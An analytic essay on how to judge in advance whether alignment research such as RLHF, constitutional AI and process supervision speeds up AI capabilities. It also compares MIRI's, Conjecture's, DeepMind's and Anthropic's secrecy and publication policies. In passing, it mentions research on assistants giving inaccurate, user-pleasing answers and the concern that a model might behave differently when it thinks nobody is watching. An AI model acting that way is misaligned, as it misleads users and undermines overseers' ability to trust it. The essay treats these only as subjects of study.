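# Judging in advance whether alignment research will advance AI capabilities

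## What a capability externality is and what a test made in advance must do

Alignment research aims at AI systems that pursue what their developers or users intend. Capabilities research aims at systems that do better across ordinary tasks, such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. The two overlap, since a system that does what people want is usually more useful. People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years over whether some of their own techniques helped bring it closer. Several organisations and researchers have proposed ways to judge this in advance. Each proposal is an ex ante test, a rule or measurement that someone applies before pursuing, publishing or adopting a technique, without knowing what will follow.

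Much of the argument goes back to one case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The company's earlier language model, GPT-3, learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it tends to continue a text when the customer wanted it to carry out a request. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported an example from Jan Leike, one of the two leads of OpenAI's alignment team. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, while InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. The article appeared on 27 January 2022, the day OpenAI announced that InstructGPT was now the default model on its API, the interface through which customers' software reaches its models. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Leike called this the first application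 of the company's alignment research to its product.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors compared answers to prompts of the sort customers submit. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. By that measure, the alignment technique did more to improve the product than making the model over a hundred times larger.

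Whether this amounts to a gain in capabilities is less obvious. Lowe and Leike thought that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. They also reported an alignment tax, meaning performance that a developer gives up by using an alignment technique. The models at first did worse on some academic tests. But customers get little use from an ability they can reach only through elaborate prompting. If general capabilities means how well a system performs across ordinary tasks, including following instructions, then InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3, wherever the underlying knowledge came from.

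### Models A, B and C

A capability externality is an increase in general capabilities that is a side effect of research aimed at safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) named this side effect and illustrated it with a graph that has general capabilities on one axis and a safety metric on the other. Starting from model A, a researcher can improve the safety score by moving to model B, which has the same general capabilities, or to model C, which is also more capable. Only the move from A to C has a capability externality.

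Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. They add that C need not be any safer than a model of its ability would have been anyway, because many safety metrics rise on their own as models improve. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike those a model saw in training. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this even without any safety work, so a method that improves anomaly detection only as much as the gain in accuracy would predict has added nothing for safety in particular. They therefore ask researchers to improve the safety-capabilities balance (how safety stands relative to general capabilities) and, if they want to be more cautious, to avoid externalities altogether.

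An externality is not by itself a harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves. An agent with a better model of the world can do more and is less likely to break things by accident, but it is also more dangerous in malicious hands. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to safety researchers spending their effort on something with mixed effects that the rest of the field is already pursuing.

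*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI developer Anthropic, argues instead that safety researchers need access to capable systems, because some safety methods only work on large models and the most serious problems may only appear in systems near human level. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply to this kind of argument that many neglected safety problems need no new capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for others to develop the capabilities that the remaining problems require. The disagreement depends mainly on whether waiting would do much harm. A test that detects an externality can't settle this, because it measures the effect on capabilities and not the effect on safety.

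### How the three techniques work

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a numerical reward, but nobody knows how to write down the reward for a goal like cleaning a table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues cited concerns about misalignment between human values and machine objectives as a motive. They showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which was better. A reward predictor learned to give each clip a total reward R, such that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). People should therefore prefer a clip that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Meanwhile, the agent trained to maximise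 the predicted reward. Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to language models, first training GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model until it scored well with the reward model. The process takes a pretrained model, some tens of thousands of prompts and the judgements of about 40 contractors, and produces a model of the same size that answers the way those contractors like.

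*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses a model to do much of the labelling. The researchers started with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and roughly ten written principles. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then ask the assistant what is harmful in that answer, and it identifies the invasion of privacy. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it warns against the idea. They repeat this process several times, drawing principles at random, and train a pretrained model on the final rewrites. That model then generates pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. The researchers train a preference model on these comparisons and on human comparisons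 about helpfulness, then use reinforcement learning as in RLHF. The resulting assistant refuses harmful requests and explains why. The method still needs people to label helpfulness and a starting model that already follows instructions.

Process supervision grades a model's reasoning step by step. Under outcome supervision, a reward model learns only from whether the final answer is right, so a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets full marks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of a model's solutions to competition-style maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution, so ten steps at 95% each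 score about 60%. To use the reward model, one samples many solutions to a problem from a separate model, the generator, and keeps the one with the highest score. The technique therefore produces a better grader. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the generator against the grader's scores, though they called that a natural next step, and anyone judging the technique's effect on capabilities has to decide whether to count that further training.

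### Which decision, and which quantity

A researcher could use a test to decide whether to pursue a line of work, whether to publish it, or whom to share it with. At the outset there are no results, so the researcher has to judge from the kind of research and a guess about its mechanism. By the time of publication, the researcher has measurements. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how a method affects a safety metric and correlates of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. This requires a method that already runs, so it can inform the decision to publish but comes late for the decision to start, although a small pilot would narrow the gap somewhat.

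Researchers can also share work only with selected recipients instead of publishing it or withholding it from everyone, though this option gets less attention. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) discusses detailed models of human cognition, which an independent institute could use to build simulated safety tests for commercial AI systems. Sharing the models only with the institute would keep them useful for this purpose, because companies could tune their systems to pass the tests if the models were published.

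Tests also differ in what they estimate:

1. whether general capabilities rise at all;
2. by how much they rise;
3. how much sooner they rise than they would have without the research, which is its counterfactual effect.

The picture of models A, B and C shows the direction and size of a technique's effect, but it has no time axis. A technique could sit far to the right of model A and still barely change the pace of AI if another laboratory was about to find it.

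Informed people also disagree most about timing. In the comments under Paul Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, and a critic tried to estimate the effect of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022 after training it with RLHF. The critic first put the effect as equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano objected that the gap between what models could do and what people thought they could do was going to close anyway, and that it would be more reasonable to estimate how much investment had been moved forward in time, and by how long. They nearly agreed about the money once it was clear that $10 billion was 2–5% of the critic's estimate of total AI investment in 2023. They still disagreed about how much holding ChatGPT back would have delayed human-level AI. Christiano guessed one to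 four weeks, and the critic's figure was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

Those estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, while Christiano thought ordinary supervised training on good dialogues would have done nearly as well. These are rough guesses, and Christiano had helped invent RLHF. Even with hindsight and a good deal of inside knowledge, the two people's estimates differ by a factor of somewhere between two and sixteen. It seems unfair to expect a test applied in 2017 or 2021 to do better on timing. It is more realistic to expect it to predict the direction and rough size of the effect.

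### Dates and cut-offs

Trying these tests on past techniques gives unreliable results if the person applying them uses later knowledge. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that by mid-2023 RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, the leading chat models of four companies. Anyone who knows this will conclude from almost any test that RLHF had a large externality. So each technique needs an adoption date and an evidence cut-off, after which no result may count.

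For RLHF, both fall on 27 January 2022. That date is slightly imprecise, because an earlier InstructGPT, trained only on written demonstrations, had been on the API since January 2021, and OpenAI said in a footnote that the new default models came from a "similar but slightly different" training method to the one in the paper. Still, the announcement is when OpenAI itself tied its alignment research to its main product. For constitutional AI and process supervision, the month of publication can stand in for the date of adoption, because any developer could copy the method from then on. A paper's own results count as evidence in deciding whether to publish, because the researchers already had them, but not in deciding whether to begin the research.

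It also matters whether the test existed by the cut-off. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, adopted nondisclosure by default, which keeps results internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them. Differential progress, meaning progress that advances safety more than it advances dangerous capabilities, is an older idea. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for it, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it into a general principle for steering technology in 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves contributed the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for individual papers. Anthropic's sorting of research by kind dates from 2023, and the capabilities correlation, which compares safety benchmarks with general capability scores across many models, dates from 2024.

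| Date | Tests | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom's paper on existential risks, source of the differential idea | |
| June 2017 | | Christiano and colleagues publish RLHF for games and simulated robots |
| 2018 | MIRI's nondisclosure by default | |
| June 2020 | Critch and Krueger's side-effect notes | |
| 27 January 2022 | | InstructGPT becomes OpenAI's default; cut-off for RLHF |
| June 2022 | Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet and paired measurements | |
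| 2022 | Sandbrink and colleagues on differential development | |
| December 2022 | | Bai and colleagues; cut-off for constitutional AI |
| March 2023 | Anthropic's three kinds of research | |
| May 2023 | | Lightman and colleagues; cut-off for process supervision |
| 2024 | Capabilities correlation | |

Most of the tests are newer than RLHF, the technique people most want to try them on. When InstructGPT became the default, MIRI's rule and the general idea of differential progress existed, but the X-Risk Sheet, Anthropic's categories and the correlation did not. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about five months after the switch, and they give language models trained on user preferences as an example of a predictable externality, because users prefer smarter models. They may well be right, but they already knew about this case when they designed their test, so a correct verdict on RLHF is weak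 evidence that the test can predict externalities.

Critch and Krueger are a better guide to what people could see beforehand. In June 2020, nineteen months before InstructGPT became the default, they attached a note on possible side effects to each of 29 research directions. Under preference learning, the family to which RLHF belongs, they warned that a system with precise knowledge of people's preferences might exploit their trust. They did not mention more capable models, although in the same entry they expected commercial uses such as personal assistants to spread over the coming decade. They did mention acceleration for a more abstract direction, writing that a predictive theory of bounded rationality (how agents with limited computing power reason) would make machine learning research more efficient and hasten progress. Because they were looking for side effects, their omission under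 preference learning is some evidence that the effect on capabilities was hard to foresee, but the evidence is weak because they offered the notes as possibilities to keep in mind and not as forecasts.

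## Withholding by default: MIRI's 2018 rule and later secrecy policies

If nobody can reliably foresee the side effects of research, an organisation can keep all its results private until someone makes a case for releasing one. MIRI (2018) announced that it would do this with most of its work. Under this policy, called nondisclosure by default, researchers can share a result with colleagues immediately, but it stays inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decides to release it, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit. They might release it to the general public, another closed safety group, or a group strongly committed to security and the common good.

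Computer scientists routinely post their papers to a free online repository. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

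MIRI was already cautious about individual results before the 2018 rule. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that it "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. By Salamon's account, it involved a moderate amount of maths and no practical engineering. Under the new rule, a result that nobody has checked stays private.

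### Why MIRI withheld its results

In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters in small steps. It called its general aim "deconfusion". Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained this as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which confused him when he was ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

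MIRI thought it very difficult to predict what an insight of this kind would lead to, and gave two analogies. The first is interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. Inventing this method takes careful thought about rounding errors, and the user gets a guarantee about the size of the error. But it doesn't make any calculation faster, so discovering it carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications that modern AI depends on. If MIRI's insights turned out like this, it would want to spread them as widely as possible so that the people building AI would adopt them.

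The other analogy is probability theory. Probability theory alone doesn't let anyone sort pictures of cats, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. Yet it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to think about their algorithms. If a successful theory of alignable optimisation had similar influence, it could open up new directions in capabilities research, and MIRI was much less sure that it should publish in that case. MIRI couldn't tell which analogy its work would resemble, so it favoured delay, potentially for a very long time. It can take five or ten years to see which ideas follow from an insight.

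The example of probability theory supports MIRI's claim that such effects are hard to foresee. It also suggests that they can be extremely slow, since mathematicians were working on probability about three centuries before anyone trained a neural network. MIRI conceded that its ideas would probably not have time to influence capabilities if deep learning was already on the brink of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Most of their impact would then come from direct use on deep-learning systems. Soares thought the worry mattered less in that case, but people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he wasn't willing to commit to a policy that was safe only if it was near.

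This concession applies much better to basic theory than to techniques for existing models. If a method already works on today's systems, a short timeline is no reassurance, because any effect on capabilities would be immediate.

MIRI also had a psychological reason for withholding research by default. Many of its researchers shied away from ideas whose possible effects on capabilities they hadn't thought through, and thinking those effects through took a lot of effort. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at retreats and in rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Researchers who limit themselves to ideas that are fine to share with everybody have to give up those that are only probably safe, and MIRI suspected that these might include most of the deep insights it was looking for. Nondisclosure by default let researchers put off assessing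 an idea's effects on capabilities until someone wanted to share it outside MIRI.

The evidence for this is thin, consisting of researchers' reports, including Soares's, about their own thinking. But the problem also occurs outside MIRI. In the comments under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong forum post linking to the announcement, Davidmanheim recognised the same problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks in case the discussion gives someone ideas.

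Finally, MIRI thought that its early results were of little use to others. Practising machine learning researchers don't use logical induction, and Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood the motivation. He compared MIRI's current work to the journals in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those hundreds of pages into three lines of equations, and most scientists lost little by waiting for him. Writing for a wide audience would also take time away from the research.

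This is in some tension with the worry about capabilities, because results that are useless to machine learning researchers won't help them build stronger systems either. MIRI could hold both views because it expected its rough ideas to become clear and powerful later. But then withholding did little to slow capabilities in 2018, and much of the immediate benefit was to MIRI's own pace, where it expected "a significant net speed-up" from the policy. An organisation that thought its research was harmless could adopt the same rule just to avoid distraction, so MIRI's adoption of it is weak evidence about how dangerous its results were.

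### What it cost and how the research went

MIRI listed the costs it expected:

- It would have more trouble attracting new researchers and judging how good they were.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its insights as they arose.
- It would get less feedback from visitors and outside scholars.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping research private would itself take effort, both socially and logistically.

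MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial. It planned to work hard on recruitment and wasn't very worried about the loss to other researchers, but thought it would probably suffer the remaining drawbacks in full. It also acknowledged that collaborating with the few outsiders who worked on similar problems would be harder. And the longer it withheld a result, the more likely someone else was to spend time finding the same thing.

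Some of the people the policy would disadvantage replied under Bensinger's post. One reader, who was planning a dissertation on AI agents with limited impact, understood the decision but expected to find it frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. Another, Donald Hobson, thought that MIRI had overlooked future recruits. He argued that many of the people who will eventually make the breakthroughs are not yet researchers, and that someone who might join in five years needs material to learn from now. He suggested that MIRI post rough scraps of its work once it understood an area well enough to be confident they were safe. Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible for an organisation concerned only with research progress, but very bad for building a field.

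Duplication may have some value, though. John Maxwell, another commenter under the post, mentioned a NASA practice in which three teams separately write the same software and the spacecraft follows the majority output, because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. He argued for several independent safety teams on similar grounds. Secrecy would help keep the teams independent, but someone would need access to all their work to compare it.

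In its review of 2018, MIRI described its progress on the new directions as steady and significant, though slower than it wanted, partly because of ordinary software problems. Scott Garrabrant, who led its older theoretical programme, had predicted MIRI's progress in five categories, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. The published work matched his prediction in two categories and fell short in three. He had predicted a 3 for the study of how an agent can model a world that contains it, but gave it a 1. More of the research had stayed private than he expected, and MIRI warned that the scores weren't a good guide to its overall progress. It then stopped registering such predictions because it couldn't tell what it would disclose the following year. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the research was slow or just unpublished.

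Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about, the attempt to find foundations that didn't rely on gradient descent, had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. He didn't name secrecy as a cause, but a lack of outside criticism could plausibly have made the execution worse or let a flaw go unnoticed. Most of MIRI's other research was still nondisclosed by default, though it released some, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment.

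Trouble with donors, at least, hadn't appeared by then. MIRI's spending rose from just over $3.75 million in 2018 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it already had strong support. Over 80% of the money it had received earlier in 2020 came from two large funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which may be able to assess unpublished work more easily than small donors can.

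In 2023 MIRI changed course again, and in 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it had expected. Its main policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

So the experiment produced less of the data Clark hoped for than one might think, because MIRI didn't run a second, open version of the same programme and outsiders haven't seen most of the results it withheld. The rule prevented some harm if any of those results would have sped up AI. Otherwise, MIRI accepted the drawbacks of secrecy without that benefit. The main project's failure makes a large effect on capabilities somewhat less likely, but failed research can still contain ideas that others could use.

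### A default still needs a judgement

Nondisclosure by default initially treats all research the same, whereas an ex ante test should distinguish between different kinds. Under MIRI's rule, a theorem about interval arithmetic and a faster way to train neural networks would both stay inside MIRI until someone looked at them. The rule shifts the burden of proof from the worried researcher, who has to explain why a result is dangerous where publication is normal, to whoever wants to publish, who has to explain why publishing is worthwhile.

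Withholding by default matters most when nobody is sure whether a result is harmful. An organisation can later release a result that turns out to be harmless, but it can't take back one it has published. If the two mistakes are about equally likely and wrongly publishing does more damage, it makes sense to withhold in doubtful cases. Withholding also meant MIRI could decide later which findings to develop, with differential technological development in mind. But someone still has to separate the doubtful cases from the clear ones, and the only criterion MIRI gave was that a release would usually rest on a specific expected benefit for safety. A result could meet that criterion and also improve capabilities a lot. A harmless result with no particular benefit might stay private for good because nobody has a reason to ask for its release.

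### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

The AI safety company Conjecture tried to turn this kind of caution into a procedure. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could directly advance AGI capabilities, and excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. It sorts information into three levels. Secret information can be shared only with named individuals, private information with a loosely defined group such as the company or part of the alignment community, and public information with anyone. Every secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it.

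When a project starts, its leader and an infohazard coordinator (the chief executive, Connor Leahy) choose its secrecy level. They review what the project covers, where written information about it already exists, and who knows or should know about it. Any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start as secret. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator must give a good reason to refuse.

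Loosening restrictions on information at Conjecture takes more work than tightening them. Everyone on a secret project, and the coordinator, must agree before it becomes private. To make private information public, all the project's members must agree, and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must approve. The company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior staff, but is lenient about mistakes.

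Unlike MIRI, Conjecture sorts its research, and it does so at the start of a project. However, almost any work on neural networks could conceivably lead to capabilities progress, so a coordinator who took the wording literally would make most technical projects secret. Conjecture's five examples are narrower, and all concern the speed of training. Three are code, a technique or a theory that lets people train networks faster. The other two are the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for this purpose and the fact that it is interested in doing so, because either piece of news would draw attention to the technique. None of the examples covers a method that makes an existing model more useful without speeding up training, so the coordinator would have to decide such a case without much guidance.

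MIRI wanted its researchers to talk freely among themselves, while Conjecture restricts information even within the company. Staff on a secret project may tell others only that they work on one, and should preferably discuss it aloud rather than in writing. A company might want this because a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If 30 people know a secret and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With three people, it is about 86%. But researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues lose some of the free exchange that MIRI adopted its rule to protect.

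### Commercial secrecy at Google DeepMind

Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its competitive edge. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), citing the same report, described a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* added that management blocked some papers entirely.

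Google had some reason to regret its earlier openness. Its researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind most of today's AI tools, but the company was late to profit from it, as Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* pointed out. A rule against helping competitors will often block the same papers as a rule against advancing capabilities, since competitors most want the methods that make models better. Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish its capabilities work and gives safety as the reason, but an outsider who sees only which papers appear might struggle to tell the two policies apart.

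Sherwood News relayed researchers' claims that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Someone trying to reduce risk would often want to publish such findings, or at least send them privately to the developer concerned. The claims come from people the newspaper interviewed, and the articles retelling them add no independent confirmation, so they show what some scientists experienced but not how often it happens.

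Keeping papers secret achieves less when the organisation builds AI itself. DeepMind can leave a method unpublished and still use it to train Gemini, Google's family of models, so the secrecy slows competitors but not Google. MIRI had no such product, so withholding a result from the public usually kept it out of commercial systems too.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes an AI tool for scientific research, told The Next Web that the restrictions would slow progress. For example, she doubted that DeepMind would release AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules. Her argument is about useful research in general, so someone who wants slower progress in AI could accept her prediction and count part of the slowdown in the policy's favour, while still regretting the loss of something like AlphaFold.

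### When several groups hold the same result

Suppose several groups have independently made the same discovery, and each will publish it if it thinks doing so would be good for the world. Each group's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus some error. The discovery comes out if even one estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high, so the discovery can come out even when publishing it is harmful and no group is reckless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

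An invented example shows how much a single organisation's secrecy helps. Suppose publishing a certain result would be harmful, and each of *n* groups, judging independently, has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If one group commits to never publishing, *n* falls by one.

| Groups holding the result | Chance that someone publishes | Chance if one group never publishes |
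|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |

A group can remove the danger completely by withholding a result that only it has, but withholding hardly makes a difference if nine other groups have the same result. MIRI was probably closer to being alone with its results in 2018, since few people worked on its problems, and it thought independent discovery became more likely over time. When several large laboratories are close to finding a technique, one organisation's silence mostly affects which of them publishes first. The table's assumption that groups judge independently is also generous, because groups that read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes. This makes the number of groups matter less than it does in the table.

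Conjecture's rule for making information public requires all members of a project to agree, so the most pessimistic one decides. Suppose a project has five members who judge independently, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging whether a result is harmful. They would all approve a harmless result only 59% of the time, and they would still need their outside advisers. They would all approve a harmful result about once in 100,000 times, but colleagues who talk to each other every day don't judge independently. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release a harmful result than to withhold a useful one.

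The better remedy for the curse is for the groups to decide together. A group that knows four others have the same result and have chosen not to publish has a strong reason to doubt its own optimism. Conjecture's policy partly provides for this. Its outside advisers give an independent check, and when it shares a secret project with another organisation, each side's coordinator has access. But groups can only consult each other about a result if they know they both have it, and Conjecture would ideally keep even the number of secret projects from anyone without a need to know. A sixth group can't tell whether five others have each found a result and withheld it or never found it, so their silence gives it no warning.

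## Sorting research by kind: Anthropic's 2023 categories

MIRI kept results private until someone argued for releasing them. Anthropic, which trains large models and publishes a lot, instead starts by sorting research by type. In its March 2023 post on its core views, it divided its projects into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science, and said it generally doesn't publish the capabilities work.

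Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at any sort of task, such as writing, processing images or playing games. Anthropic's examples are making large language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms. This research also produces the models that the company's alignment researchers study.

Alignment capabilities research develops new ways to train systems to be more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable. Anthropic's examples include RLHF, constitutional AI, debiasing, debate (models argue opposite sides to help a person judge the answer) and automated red-teaming (one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave).

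Alignment science is research into whether systems are really aligned, how well the training methods work, and whether those methods will keep working on more capable systems. It includes mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the computations inside a neural network, and influence functions, which trace an output back to the training examples that contributed to it. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities researchers to a blue team, which builds defences, and alignment scientists to a red team, which looks for weaknesses in them. Some of Anthropic's work on honesty falls on the border between the two categories.

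Anthropic avoids publishing capabilities work because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities progress. It also aims to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities, even without publishing a paper. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the time of the post, it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

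When a reader asked where Anthropic draws the line, an employee replied that the company considers no research area automatically safe to publish. Staff weigh the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI capabilities, and difficult cases go through a formal review. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe.

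The post discusses this trade-off at length without using the term "capability externality". Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it also thought that excessive caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier, dramatically slowing vital research.

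### What decides the category

Anthropic's definitions imply that a project should be categorized by what it aims to improve, though Anthropic doesn't state this as a rule. An alignment method can therefore make a lot of money and still count as alignment. Anthropic says that such methods are often economically valuable, but don't have to be. A new algorithm might be less efficient than the alternatives, or become useful only once systems are more capable.

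The rule is easy to apply on the first day of a project, before there is anything to measure, because a researcher needs only an honest description of the goal.

The category has to depend on the research's immediate goal, though. Anthropic does capabilities research partly to get models for its alignment research, so if the ultimate motive decided the category, nearly everything it does would count as alignment. The team that trained GPT-3 included several of Anthropic's future founders, and one of their motives was to move towards AIs that could read and write, because it would be easier to experiment with human values on such systems. GPT-3 was therefore partly an alignment project by motive, but it counts as capabilities research under Anthropic's definitions because the team directly improved general performance with language.

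Even the immediate goal can be ambiguous. Alignment capabilities research aims partly to make systems more helpful, and a more helpful system is usually better at the tasks people give it. If a team improves a reinforcement learning algorithm because its RLHF training is unstable, the team could honestly describe the project as better reinforcement learning or as more reliable RLHF. Anthropic would normally withhold the project under the first description but might well publish it under the second. Researchers generally like to publish, so they have some reason to prefer the alignment description.

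### Whether RLHF was "really" safety research

Anthropic finds the categories useful partly because people in AI safety often debate whether RLHF, which also generates economic value, "really" was safety research. Anthropic believes it was, and argues that later safety methods built on RLHF, that such work makes models better research assistants, and that its commercial value may persuade developers to invest in safety.

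Later methods did depend on RLHF. Constitutional AI started from an RLHF-trained assistant, and Anthropic says that its AI-generated evaluations and its work on automated red-teaming and debate wouldn't have been possible without RLHF. But these methods needed a capable language model just as much, and it would be odd to call training GPT-3 safety research for that reason. It's also unclear whether they needed RLHF specifically. If Christiano was right that ordinary supervised training would have worked nearly as well for ChatGPT, it might have supported much of the later safety work too.

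As for research assistance, Anthropic argues that alignment capabilities work makes models more honest and more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction. A model that follows instructions is a better assistant than one that only continues a text, but the effect on honesty is more mixed. In an October 2023 paper listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers studied assistants that give inaccurate answers because users like them. Their analysis suggested that human feedback contributes to this.

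A bigger problem is that a good assistant for alignment research is probably also a good assistant for capabilities research. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes Jan Leike acknowledging this in March 2022. He thought a system very similar to a useful alignment assistant could plausibly accelerate AI progress more than alignment, because empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on much the same work as other machine learning researchers.

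By 2026 there was evidence of both uses. In April Anthropic reported that autonomous AI agents had outperformed human researchers on an open alignment problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from the help of AI. RLHF is one of many things that made these models useful, so it's hard to say how much credit or blame it deserves. But someone who counts the help it gives alignment researchers in its favour should also take into account the help it gives capabilities researchers.

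Finally, Anthropic suggests that developers may invest more in safety, and in detecting failures, if they see that alignment research makes models more valuable to people. This seems plausible for the parts of alignment that customers notice, such as whether an assistant follows instructions. A company has much less commercial reason to check whether the model would behave differently if its inputs suggested that nobody was watching. The incentive also depends on the product improving, and critics of RLHF count roughly that improvement as the externality.

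Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since described another way to spread good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, according to remarks quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The practice only has to attract staff, so this approach could work for safety measures that do nothing for capabilities.

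I think this is best read as a case that RLHF was worth doing for safety's sake.

### Side effects and adoption

Sorting research by its aim is a poor way to find side effects, because researchers don't aim at them. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's picture, a method that leads from model A to the equally capable model B may have the same aim as one that leads from A to the more capable model C. Both methods count as alignment capabilities research in Anthropic's categories.

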